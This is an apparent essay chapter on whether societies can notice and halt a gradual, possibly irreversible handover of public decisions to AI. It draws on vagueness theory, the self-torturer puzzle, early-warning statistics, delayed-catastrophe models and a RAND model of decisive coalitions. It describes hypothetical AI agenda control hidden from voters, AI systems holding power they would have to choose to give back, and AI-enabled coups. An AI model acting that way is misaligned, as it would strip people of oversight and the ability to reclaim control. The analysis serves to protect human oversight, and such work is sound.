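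A society can also lose skills without any individual losing them. Suppose two of the forty officials retire each year, and their replacements, who trained with an AI system that supplied the answers, reach only half their predecessors' ability. The office's average skill falls to 75% after ten years and 50% after twenty. Researchers who tested the same officials every year until retirement would find no decline in any of them.

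## Whether there is a last safe step

When an office's skilled officials retire a few at a time, nobody can say which retirement left it unable to do its work without AI. Delegation across a whole society seems similar. Precaution still has to begin at some point, and wherever that is, someone can object that one more handover to AI would make no difference.

This objection is a version of the sorites paradox. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) gives the standard example of a heap of sand. A million grains can make a heap, and because "heap" has no sharp boundary, removing one grain cannot turn a heap into something else. Repeating this reasoning often enough leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

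The same argument about delegation starts with an imaginary country that has 10,000 kinds of public decision, all equally important. The country hands them to AI systems one at a time. Each handover slightly reduces its ability to take decisions back, and by the end it has none left.

1. When people make all 10,000 kinds of decision, they are in control.
2. If people are in control after some number of handovers, they are still in control after one more.
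3. Therefore, people are in control after 10,000 handovers, when they decide nothing and can take nothing back.

The first premise is plainly true and the conclusion is plainly false. The argument gets from one to the other only by applying the second premise 10,000 times, so the second premise must be wrong. But rejecting it seems to commit us to a last safe step. For example, people might have been in control after the 5,127th handover and lost control with the 5,128th. This is hard to believe of any particular handover.

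Philosophers call premises of this kind tolerance principles, and Luke Elson discusses them in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016). Most philosophers agree that these principles are false, however compelling they seem, but disagree about how they fail.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, the argument also needs a finite series of cases, ordered on a single dimension that decides whether the word applies. Handovers vary much more than grains of sand do, and a few, such as giving an AI system command of an army, are objectionable on their own. The paradox concerns the thousands of smaller ones.

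### Three theories of vagueness

Suppose everyone agrees that people are clearly in control up to the 4,000th handover and clearly not in control from the 6,000th on. The main theories of vagueness describe the handovers in between differently.

According to the epistemic theory, control ends at one exact handover, but we do not know which, and perhaps cannot. A regulator who wants to be nearly certain that people remain in control would have to stop at about the 4,000th handover, and no further research would justify stopping later. Many people cannot believe that our loose use of the word "control" could pick out one handover among thousands. The theory is attractive because it requires no change to ordinary logic.

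Supervaluationists think that our use of the word leaves a range of admissible boundaries, and that a statement is true if it is true wherever in that range we draw the line. On this view, "There is a last safe step" is true because there is one wherever we draw the line, although no particular handover is definitely the last safe one. A legislature could draw a line within the range without making a factual mistake, much as it does when it sets the age of adulthood. But if the law allows handovers only while people are definitely in control, it must stop them where the range begins, again at about the 4,000th.

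On the degree theory, "people are in control" can be partly true. If its degree of truth falls evenly from 1 to 0 between the 4,000th handover and the 6,000th, each handover in that range lowers it by only 0.0005. The second premise is almost perfectly true each time we use it, but the small shortfalls add up. This theory fits precaution that tightens gradually. Someone who prefers a single trigger could put it where the degree reaches 0.9, after 4,200 handovers, though 0.89 would be just as defensible. If it is half true that people are in control, they are midway between having control and lacking it. This is different from having an even chance of ruin, because degrees of truth are not probabilities.

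The choice of theory therefore makes less difference to policy than one might expect. Whichever theory is right, anyone who wants people to stay clearly in control should act near the early end of the range. None of the theories makes that early end sharp, since nobody could show that clear control lasts until the 4,000th handover rather than the 3,990th. The meaning of "control" doesn't settle the exact number, so whoever sets the trigger must choose it on other grounds.

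### Vagueness and ignorance

The agency that started with twelve units of recovery capacity could no longer make a full return once it reached its seventh handover. That limit was precise, even if the agency's director did not know where it was. A director unsure whether the agency had started with ten units or fourteen would not know whether the limit came at the sixth handover or the eighth, but an audit could settle the question.

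Suppose an AI system drafts every decision on tax appeals, officials change one in fifty and sign them all, and the director knows exactly how the office works. There may still be no definite answer to whether the officials control the appeals, and an audit would not provide one.

If there is a real limit and people don't know where it is, it makes sense to fund research and to stay away from the places where it might be. If the only problem is a vague word, there is nothing to discover, and no one point in the borderline zone is especially harmful. People can then draw a line by agreement, but they can't move a real limit that way. A law permitting the twelve-unit agency to make eight handovers would not have changed what happened at the seventh.

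Real cases usually involve both problems. The standards for a full return, such as how long it may take, are vague, but once people settle them, they can investigate where the limit lies.

### The self-torturer

Gradual delegation would remain difficult even if everyone agreed about the words and the facts, because each step might still look worth taking. Quinn (1990) invented an example with this structure in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out and compare the settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He must then either leave it there or advance it by one, and he can never turn it back. Each advance earns him $10,000.

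The man cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he seems to have a good reason to advance every week. But he can tell distant settings apart, and the highest are agonising. At 1,000 he would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences are cyclic. Such cycles violate standard rational choice theory, but his preferences look like those of most people, who want more money and would not accept torture for it.

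The puzzle arises even when each increase in pain is large enough to feel. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that accepting a slight but noticeable increase for a large sum seems just as reasonable as accepting an imperceptible one, and that it still seems unreasonable to keep accepting until the pain is unbearable.

They also consider a forgetful version of the man. Each week he remembers no earlier offers, blames his pain on an accident and expects no further offers. He takes the money every time and ends in agony, but he does not seem irrational. A ministry could resemble him if each new team of managers took the current amount of delegation as normal and did not know how it had grown. None of the proposed solutions could help the ministry unless it had records that outlasted its staff.

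### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though he will prefer the next setting when he gets there. *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (Andreou, 2015) quotes the principle that a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all later facts "still binds". For delegation, this would justify a fixed limit, such as a minimum share of tax appeals that officials must decide themselves. Later ministers would have to respect the limit even when handing a few more appeals to AI looked like an improvement. The condition about anticipating later facts is a weakness, because AI systems improve quickly and in ways that are hard to predict. A minister who wants to drop the limit can often point to something nobody foresaw.

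*The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) reviews several plan-based solutions, including the philosopher Erik Carlson's method for choosing the stopping point. Neighbouring settings are too alike for the man to compare reliably, so he considers only widely spaced ones, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list but finds 350 worse than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300. A government could similarly review its condition after every fifty handovers and compare it with all its earlier conditions, including the first.

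White objects that an appeal to plans cannot explain the mistake of someone who never made one. If the man vaguely assumes that he will stop in time and then advances to 1,000, he has clearly made a mistake, even though he has broken no plan. White proposes that we should refuse a step if every reasonable plan we could have made at the start would have excluded it. The rule applies only if we knew enough at the start to plan and nothing relevant has since changed in a way we could not have foreseen.

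White's version is more useful for delegation, because governments can drift into dependence without ever setting a limit. Officials would ask whether they would have agreed at the beginning to a plan that included the handover they are now considering. They might disagree about the answer, but they could not excuse themselves by saying that no law had required them to stop.

Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that the next advance may be better than staying put, but denies that the man ought to make it. Suppose he has resolved to stop at a certain setting because he expects the next $10,000 to tempt him. He could then pass that setting only by accidentally knocking the dial, which he cannot choose to do, or by reconsidering his resolution because of the same temptation it was meant to resist. Portmore thinks reconsidering would be a mistake unless something relevant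 had changed, such as his preferences.

Portmore's argument oddly implies that the man would be better off if his hand slipped, although he should not turn the dial deliberately. It would still help defenders of a limit on delegation, who could admit that the next handover would save money and do no noticeable harm, and still refuse it. The trigger would bind only those who had already resolved to stop, which is a reason to resolve early. Portmore's main reason for the principle is that it seems intuitively right, and a minister under pressure to cut costs might not share the intuition.

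### Whether the next step is harmless

In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Arntzenius and McCarthy reject the assumption that neighbouring settings are equally painful, and argue that Quinn's case gives no reason to revise the standard theory. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the argument by supposing that the man tries the settings many times in varying order and describes each one. Because he describes the lowest and highest settings differently, how often he uses each description must change somewhere between neighbours. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time, using "moderately painful" for the rest. He should then expect a little more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the extra pain will no longer be worth the extra money.

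If this is right, researchers could locate a trigger for delegation by measurement even when nobody notices the effect of a single handover. But measuring the difference between neighbouring settings would take a very large number of trials. Researchers would need about 65,000 at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 96.3% to 96% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 60 to detect a fall from 96% to 80%. This gives governments another reason to compare widely separated conditions, for instance by testing every few years how often officials can run a service without AI.

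Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the man may care only about what he feels now, in which case statistics about his descriptions at other times are irrelevant. They also think the solution fails when each act carries the same independent risk, as in one of their two hypotheses about smoking. These objections matter less for delegation, because people care whether they can take back control of decisions even if they feel no change, and because the danger mostly builds up from one handover to the next.

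Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, defends the standard theory by comparing the dial with pollution. Economists assume that some pollution is worth accepting for the goods that come with it, but that past an optimal level, more pollution does society more harm than good. The man's wellbeing must likewise rise, peak and then fall. In Elson's simple model, each advance adds 5 units of value from money, and the harm from pain is about 1.33 raised to the power of the setting. A few of the resulting values follow.

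| Setting | Value of money | Harm from pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 9.9 | 30.1 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 12 | 60 | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

The best setting is 10, but the man loses only about a tenth of the possible value if he stops anywhere from 8 to 12. When the curve is smooth, he loses little by making a somewhat arbitrary choice near the top. If moving from 10 to 11 caused ruin, he would lose everything by making the same small error.

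Budolfson doubts that the man could find the optimum beforehand, because trying a setting briefly does not show what it is like to live with the pain and the money for years. He advises the man to keep advancing until he can tell that he has passed the best point, then stop. Budolfson compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000. Each day, a player who stays in wins $10,000 if the drawn number is greater than the number of days played, and otherwise loses $100. The player should obviously stay in until the first loss.

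This works because overshooting costs only $100. If the player would instead lose all previous winnings, then after 500 wins the next day offers 499 chances in 500 of gaining $10,000 and one chance in 500 of losing $5 million. The expected loss is now slightly greater than the expected gain, so a player who wants to maximise expected winnings should stop. A player who follows this rule still has only an even chance of getting that far. With delegation, passing the limit could mean ruin, so ruin-restricted precaution must not wait until people can tell that they have gone too far.

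### Vague projects and categories of outcome

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the man's mistake lies in the whole pattern of his choices. He wants a life relatively free of pain, which they call a vague project. Such a project requires many acts of a certain type but no particular one. He must therefore refuse the money at some point, and he is permitted to refuse before it becomes clear that one more advance would spoil his life. If he never refuses, he has been irrational over the whole period, even if no single advance was irrational.

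Keeping decisions in human hands could be a vague project too. An official could then refuse a harmless-looking handover for the sake of the project, without proving that this one mattered. A government that never refused any handover would be at fault. But this reasoning only permits refusal and never requires it at a particular moment. White objects that the permission also needs limits. If a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation, someone who could just as easily finish an article at home should not stay at the office to write it, even though writing the article is a vague project.

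Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast vague projects with buying milk on a walk home past seven grocery shops. The walker need not stop at any particular one of the first six shops, but after passing them all must stop at the seventh. Likewise, if the managers of the twelve-unit agency knew its limit and wanted to keep full return possible, they had to refuse the seventh handover. A known limit therefore requires people to stop at a definite step, while under an unknown limit or a vague aim they may be permitted, but not required, to stop at any given step.

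Elson thinks that Tenenbaum and Raffman have not found an exception to standard choice theory, because the puzzle is just another sorites. If it were always better to advance, the man would have to go to setting 1,000. But "it is always better to advance" is a tolerance principle, and it is false at some point. Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated this objection and replied that the man is judging whether a little more pain is worth $10,000, not searching for the last bearable pain. Elson answers that this comparison can also be vague. In some zone it is unclear whether the next advance is worth it, and the man may pick any setting there, since none is clearly better than another. If he stops outside the zone, he has clearly stopped too early or too late.

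Elson's reply suggests that a trigger may need to come before human control is in doubt. Elson remarks that a rational man would stop long before the last bearable pain. Similarly, it may become unclear whether further handovers are worth the loss of recovery capacity long before it becomes unclear whether people are in control. In the country with 10,000 kinds of decision, doubts about whether handovers are worthwhile might begin at the 2,000th, and doubts about control at the 4,000th. A government that waited for doubts about control would have made 2,000 handovers that were, at best, of doubtful value.

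Elson also considers a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. One stone never seems to matter, so he keeps putting off the work. Once it is too late to finish, he has no reason to start, since a partial cairn is useless to him. The self-torturer is different because, however far he has gone, going further only makes things worse. Full return of human control resembles the cairn, since a society either can achieve it or cannot. But recovering control of half its decisions would still be worth a great deal, so a society that had missed its trigger would have good reason to stop, even late.

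Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, shifts attention from whether one setting is better than another to whether a setting is good or terrible. As Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences*, the man would prefer another setting to any he stops at, so he cannot avoid leaving some preference unsatisfied. But he can avoid ending up with a terrible outcome when good ones were available. No single advance clearly takes him from good to merely okay, so Andreou applies the requirement to avoid a terrible outcome to the whole series of advances.

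Thoma questions whether categories are necessary, because a rule about preferences can serve much of the same purpose. The rule excludes an option if the man prefers some alternative to it, and that alternative also beats every other option that the excluded one beats. For example, moderate pain with a lot of money would exclude agony with more money. Budolfson argues that an ordinary ranking from best to worst can also explain the categories.

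Categories have a practical advantage for a public body whichever explanation is right. Officials could define in advance what counts as being clearly able to take decisions back, for example that trained staff could run every essential service for a month without AI. They would then stop further handovers while the country still met that definition. The ruin test would apply to this condition, so officials would not need to show that the next handover would be the one to cause a failure.

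### From one dial to a whole society

Quinn's self-torturer can never turn his dial back, but people can reverse most early handovers of control. A society can therefore go somewhat past a sensible stopping point and return, which is a reason to allow more freedom at the start. Delegation becomes more like the dial as the society loses its ability to recover. The self-torturer can also try the highest setting before choosing, and pain warns him that something is wrong. A society has neither advantage, because nobody can try out a permanent loss of control, and people who are losing control may feel only relief.

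The man also makes all of his choices himself and bears all the harm from them. A firm that delegates keeps most of the savings but shares the loss of human control with everyone else. It may therefore prefer the next handover out of self-interest, even without cyclic preferences. Because thousands of firms and offices each decide how much to delegate, none of them can carry out a plan for the total amount delegated.

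Andreou (2005) argues in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that the difficulty would remain even if everyone acted together. Environmental damage often comes from many effects that are individually negligible. Even a collective with no internal conflicts could destroy its environment by following informed and understandable preferences, because it might prefer to pollute slightly more every time. Portmore gives the example of an authority deciding how many citizens must reduce their emissions. The authority may always prefer to exempt one more person, yet still prefer exempting nobody to exempting everyone.

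Elson makes a related point about governments in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026). The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that one person's pleasure drive in a gas-guzzling car does no meaningful harm, so climate change is a problem for governments. But a slightly higher aviation tax in one medium-sized country would also make a negligible difference to the climate, and it might close a regional airport and put people out of work. A government can therefore use the same reasoning to excuse its own inaction.

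If Andreou's argument holds here, a single authority over all delegation would solve only part of the problem. It could stop firms from shifting harm onto one another, but it would still face an attractive handover every week and would need a rule for when to stop. Its task would also be harder than a climate authority's in one respect, because scientists can measure greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, but nobody has an agreed unit for how much control people have handed over.

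### Whether an arbitrary limit can be rational

Elson would accept an occasional ache in one arm for £50,000, and says that stopping at £40,000 or £60,000 would also be reasonable. People set many limits this way. They aim for eight hours of sleep, not seven hours and 55 minutes, and governments chose 2°C as a limit for global warming. The reasons for these limits are too rough to rule out slightly different ones, but Elson thinks people should keep to the limits anyway.

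This seems right when a range of stopping points is acceptable and none is clearly better than the others. A person who refuses to stop without a reason for that exact point will never stop, because no such reason exists. The only way to get an acceptable result is to pick a point. The range itself still needs a defence, because the vagueness of "control" doesn't justify every limit. A limit of three handovers out of 10,000 would give up almost every benefit of AI, and a limit of 9,990 would protect almost nothing.

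A hidden limit leaves less room for arbitrary choice. If the limit is equally likely to lie at any of 100 steps, someone who stops after 40 steps is twice as likely to have crossed it as someone who stops after 20. Because the risks differ, people first have to weigh them against the benefits of going further. An arbitrary choice is reasonable only among the stopping points they still cannot rank.

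Precaution does not have to wait until someone finds the last safe step. A minister might ask why a limit of 2,000 handovers should block the 2,001st, which is no more dangerous than the 2,000th. Defenders of the limit can agree that 2,001 would have been an equally good number, but reply that the same argument would justify the 2,002nd handover and every one after it, leaving no limit at all.

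## Whether irreversibility can be recognised in time

A limit on delegation would be easier to defend if people could tell when they were nearing the point of no return. Recognising irreversibility in time could mean predicting that point, noticing that it has passed, or verifying that people can still take back full control.

People can directly test only whether they can still take back control. If a tax authority turns off its AI system for a month and its officials decide every appeal to the usual standard, that one trial shows they can take appeals back. To show that the authority has passed the point of no return, someone would have to rule out every way back, including ways nobody has tried. A failed trial is a bad sign, but officials might succeed next time with better training. The only way to check a prediction of when the authority will pass that point is to keep delegating until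 then, when it is too late to act on the result.

Prediction would still be useful if we could learn from other systems what signs appear as a system nears a limit. Ecologists have looked for such signs for about twenty years, with mixed results.

### Early warning from slow recovery

In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden collapse. Researchers call this critical slowing down. It is attractive because people might be able to use it to detect a nearby limit without a detailed model of the system.

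Suppose that *x* is a system's distance from its point of balance. The system returns towards balance at rate *λ*, while random shocks of strength *σ* push it about:

d*x* = −*λx* d*t* + *σ* d*B*.

Here d*B* stands for the random shock in each short interval. The shocks add variance, a measure of how widely *x* scatters, at the rate *σ*². The pull towards balance removes it at 2*λ* times its current level. The two cancel when

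variance = *σ*² / 2*λ*.

The correlation between two readings taken a time Δ*t* apart is e^(−*λ*Δ*t*). As *λ* falls, the system fluctuates more widely and successive readings become more similar.

| Recovery rate *λ*, per day | Days to recover halfway | Variance, if *σ* = 1 | Correlation between readings a day apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5 | 0.90 |
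| 0.05 | 13.9 | 10 | 0.95 |

A standard equation for sudden collapse, d*x*/d*t* = *r* − *x*², shows why *λ* might fall beforehand. Here *x* now stands for the state of the system, and *r* for a condition that slowly worsens. The system balances at *x* = √*r*, where its recovery rate is 2√*r*. When *r* reaches zero, both the balance point and the pull towards it disappear. Most of the slowing comes late. When *r* has fallen by half, the recovery rate is still 71% of its original value, and when *r* has fallen by 90%, the rate is still 32%.

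The method has worked on small drones. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) damaged propeller blades in stages and recorded rotor speeds over 247 flights. With 10% blade damage, a drone flew almost as well as an intact one because its controller compensated, but the correlation between successive rotor-speed readings had already risen. In a randomly chosen pair of one damaged and one undamaged flight, the damaged one would show the higher correlation about 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% at 15%. The drone sometimes lost control at 15% damage and consistently near 30%.

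This is encouraging for detecting a loss of skill that office staff cover up by working harder. But van Beers and colleagues point out that the signal does not show how far away the limit is, and that it must be compared with a healthy baseline. A second drone with a different controller could still hover at 55% damage. A government that began measuring after twenty years of delegation would have no healthy baseline.

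### False alarms and missed collapses

Results are much worse where data are scarce. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) tested the usual indicators under favourable assumptions, using simulated data from stable systems and from systems approaching the kind of collapse the indicators are designed to detect. With the alarm set to go off falsely in 5% of stable cases, rising variance detected 25% of the collapses in a simulated animal population. In models fitted to a laboratory population of water fleas and to a climate record from Antarctic ice, it detected about 5%, which is no better than chance. Detecting 90% of collapses would have meant false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of stable cases respectively.

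A method that compared explicit models of decline and stability did better on the same three data sets, detecting 61%, 34% and 100% of collapses at the 5% false-alarm rate. The 100% rate came from the ice record, which had 121 data points, compared with 16 in the water-flea record.

Past collapses can also make the indicators look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations in which conditions never worsened, and examined 266 that died out by chance. Shortly before dying out, these were more likely than the others to show rising variance and correlation, because a run of bad luck looks like a trend. A historian who studied only collapsed civilisations could make the same mistake, finding "warning signs" in societies where nothing had been deteriorating. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and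 Hastings, 2013) adds that slowing down does not precede every sudden shift and sometimes occurs without one.

A warning signal can appear before a collapse without being useful for predicting it. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed temperatures inside ten Italian beehives. Mites infested five of the colonies, which collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The variance and correlation of the temperature readings often rose in the hives that collapsed, but they also rose in the healthy ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect discrimination between the two groups and 0.5 is chance, rising variance scored 0.53 and rising correlation 0.38, even with a reading every 20 minutes.

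Average temperature, which tends to fall as a colony weakens, was the simplest indicator in the bee study and also the best, with a score of 0.66. Ten hives are too few to put much weight on that figure, but it suggests measuring a system's condition before analysing its fluctuations. For a tax authority, that would mean counting how many officials can still decide an appeal unaided.

### Why past data do not give a date

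Even a real slowdown in recovery is weak evidence of when a limit will be reached. In the equation for sudden collapse, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line if conditions worsen steadily, so an analyst could extend the line to zero to estimate the date of collapse. Suppose a recovery rate was 2 in 1950 and 1.73 in 2000. Its square fell from 4 to 3, and the line reaches zero in 2150. If the true figure for 2000 was 1.58, the date becomes 2083, and if it was 1.87, the date becomes 2350. An error of less than 10% in one measurement can therefore move the date by up to two centuries. Climate records contain errors of this kind, which is one reason scientists cannot reliably use them to predict when a tipping point, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, will occur.

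Extrapolating a trend also assumes that the future will resemble the past. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of systems in which a slow one drives a faster one. If the slow system tips, conditions for the fast one start changing faster than its history would suggest, and a warning may appear only while the slow system is already tipping. Kulveit and colleagues expect such connections between the economy and the state. If they are right, humans could rapidly lose control over a few years, after decades of gradual political change.

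### What carries over to institutions

Recovery time after an AI outage is the most natural thing for an institution to measure. If officials need two days to return to their normal pace of decisions in the first year after the handover of appeals, and six days five years later, the increase is worth knowing about even if nobody can say where the limit is. But the authority has to measure how quickly officials regain that pace while the system is still down. If it measures how quickly the backlog clears once the system returns, recovery will seem to improve every year, because better AI will clear the backlog faster.

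The variance of an institution's results is a poorer guide. If an AI system halves the size of everyday disturbances, the recovery rate can fall to a quarter without changing the variance. Correlation between readings avoids this problem because it does not depend on the size of the disturbances, but it requires a great many readings. A drone's sensors take many each second, while an authority that can only take readings from outages might have two a year.

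The theory also requires conditions to change slowly compared with recovery, but AI systems can improve in months, while officials take years to train. Some limits can also be reached without any slowing in recovery. The agency with twelve units of recovery capacity passed its point of no return by using up a stock, and its ability to undo the latest step stayed the same until the stock was gone.

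*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) also distinguishes how quickly a system recovers within a state from how likely it is to leave that state. In one of its examples, recovery time roughly doubled while the distance to the edge of the state halved, but the two need not change together. An office with five reserve officials might cope with one-day outages as well as ever after three of them leave, yet be unable to survive a long one. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, have derived three indicators of AI risk from ecological models, but the record with bees and water fleas suggests that deriving an indicator is easier than getting reliable warnings from it.

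### Catastrophes that arrive after a delay

All these methods look for signs that a limit is approaching, but it might already have been crossed, with the consequences still to come. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) compares this to skating on thin ice. The first crack is the trigger, and the skater may have some time to turn back towards the shore before the ice breaks. In the paper's model, the planner cannot observe the trigger.

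In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner controls a stock, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere or the number of people infected in a pandemic. For delegation, the stock would be the amount of decision-making people have handed over. If the stock exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. Lowering the stock afterwards can reduce the damage but cannot prevent the catastrophe. Each rise to an untried level is therefore an experiment whose result may come years later. Liski and Salanié define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier experiments have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has yet arrived.

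Their formula becomes simple if all the experimenting took place at once, *t* years ago. Let *F* be the probability, judged beforehand, that the threshold lay within the range people tried. Let *α* be the yearly rate at which triggered catastrophes arrive, so that the average delay is 1/*α*. The legacy is then

*F*e^(−*αt*) / (1 − *F* + *F*e^(−*αt*)).

The numerator is the chance that people have triggered a catastrophe that has not yet arrived. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that they triggered nothing. If *F* is 50% and the average delay is 20 years, the legacy is still 38% after ten years without a catastrophe, 27% after twenty, and 5% after about sixty. If the average delay is five years, it is 12% after ten.

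A period without disaster is even less reassuring if the experiments continue. Suppose again that a limit is equally likely to lie at any of 100 steps, and that people take one step a year. If catastrophe follows the crossing of the limit by an average of 20 years, the chance that they have already triggered one is about 14% after 20 uneventful years, 27% after 50 and 50% after 80. If they stop after 50 years and nothing happens for another 20, the chance falls to about 12%, because new steps are no longer adding to the risk.

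Liski and Salanié assume that a triggered catastrophe has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived before. Delegation might well be different. If an office depends on officials who trained before AI, and the last of them will retire in thirty years, a fatal loss of training today may cause no trouble until then, and twenty-nine calm years would not be evidence that the office was safe.

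The right response to a high legacy depends on whether retreat would help. In one version of the pandemic example, the planner puts the economy first, and retreat would do little to limit the damage. A higher legacy then justifies letting infections rise further, to benefit from economic output while it lasts. In another version, the planner puts lives first and imposes an early lockdown, then relaxes it as the calm continues and the legacy fades.

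When the catastrophe is a permanent loss of control, the fatalistic version would justify more delegation only if people were almost certain that the point of no return had passed, which is what they would find hardest to establish. Believing that it is "probably too late" would not be enough. In the model, a legacy of 27% (a 27% chance that the catastrophe has already been triggered) reduces the expected loss from triggering a new one by only 27%. If the loss is enormous, 73% of it is still enormous.

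Delay also worsens a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. If harm from delegation appears only a generation later, people will learn of it even later, but their dependence will grow as fast as usual. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For delegation, this requires finding out early whether correction is still possible, which people can do without waiting for the harm.

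### Measuring who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, approach the problem by tracking who has the power to decide. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and centres on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle an outcome if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any single member would end that power.

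Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways AI could erode human agency: people could lose their places in decisions (disenfranchisement), AI systems could gain places (enfranchisement), or AI systems could determine which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

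For example, on a board of five humans that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

| Board | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, after two leave | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |
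| Five people, with an AI system choosing the options | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The number and size of the minimal coalitions both change when two people leave without replacement. If AI systems replace the two people, only the membership changes, so an analyst who tracked only number and size would miss the replacement.

Agenda control is the hardest to catch. Five people still vote, so anyone who examines only the vote will conclude that nothing has happened. The AI system appears in the bottom row because an option needs its approval to reach the board, where three people must then vote for it. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that this would be practically invisible, because people would not know about the options they never saw.

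The measures also depend on whether an analyst records formal or real power. A board that signs whatever its AI system recommends has the same formal coalitions as one that argues over every case. Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system has authority over.

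Override rates are easy to misread, because they should fall as an AI system improves. If a system gets 20 of 1,000 appeals wrong and officials overturn 20 decisions, they may have caught every mistake or overturned 20 good decisions and caught none. An authority can tell the difference by planting cases with known errors and counting how many the officials find.

Accuracy is no more reliable as a measure of human control. Researchers at MIT have modelled a community in which AI gives people good information and so weakens their reason to learn for themselves. The community's shared knowledge then declines, because it depended on people's individual learning. In this model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. A government that monitored only the AI's accuracy would see improvement while the danger grew.

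### The end state in the RAND model

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux propose this end state as a reference point for judging how far a society is from irreversibility.

A country in the end state has concentrated power, but AI does not necessarily hold it. A human dictator satisfies the definition, and so does a junta of nine generals who must all agree. Taken literally, the definition even covers a country where nothing can happen without every citizen's consent, because the only decisive coalition is then the whole population. If three AI systems ran a country by majority vote, no person would have any say, but the country would not have reached the end state because there would be three minimal coalitions. An analyst needs the membership measure to tell these cases apart.

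Power concentrated in a few people might still count as ruin, even if no AI system takes control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that rulers with loyal AI systems could replace striking workers and even their own supporters, which would make their hold on power unusually stable. It is therefore less of a problem if a measure gives the same result whether an AI system or a dictator holds power, provided that nobody reads it as a measure of AI control.

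Whether the end state is permanent depends partly on how many members the coalition has. Gafni (2025) studies groups that use their voting rule to decide whether to replace that same rule. Under certain assumptions about what voters expect, only a dictatorship can never be voted out. This supports the idea that a coalition of one is permanent under its own rules, but gives less support for the permanence of a larger coalition. The result also concerns only formal rules, whereas people have overthrown dictators without a vote, and members may keep a rule forever because they no longer want to replace it, even if they could.

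The end state probably comes too late to serve as a warning. Boudreaux gives three reasons people could not return from it. The AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might lack the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The last two could apply long before a single coalition decided everything. A country might have thousands of decisive coalitions that all include people, but none whose human members could do the work without AI. The country would then have much less time left than its distance from the end state suggests.

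Sienicki and Sienicki draw this distinction between how much influence people have now and how likely they are to lose it permanently. Two ministries with identical coalitions would score the same on the measures, even if only one kept trained staff in reserve and could therefore take back control of its decisions. Moon and Boudreaux seem to recognise this, because they also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that governments set minimum levels of human participation in areas such as defence and critical infrastructure.

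### Drills that take functions back

In a reversal drill, an organisation turns off an AI system for a set period to test whether people can still do its work. The drill is more informative if it is unannounced, lasts long enough for a backlog to build up, and includes the usual number of difficult cases. It should also test whether people can tell when the system has gone wrong. In a study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots could still fly by hand, but many could not identify a faulty instrument.

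Passing a drill proves only that humans could resume control of that function at that time, for as long as the drill lasted. Even if every function passes, a full return to human control may not be possible.

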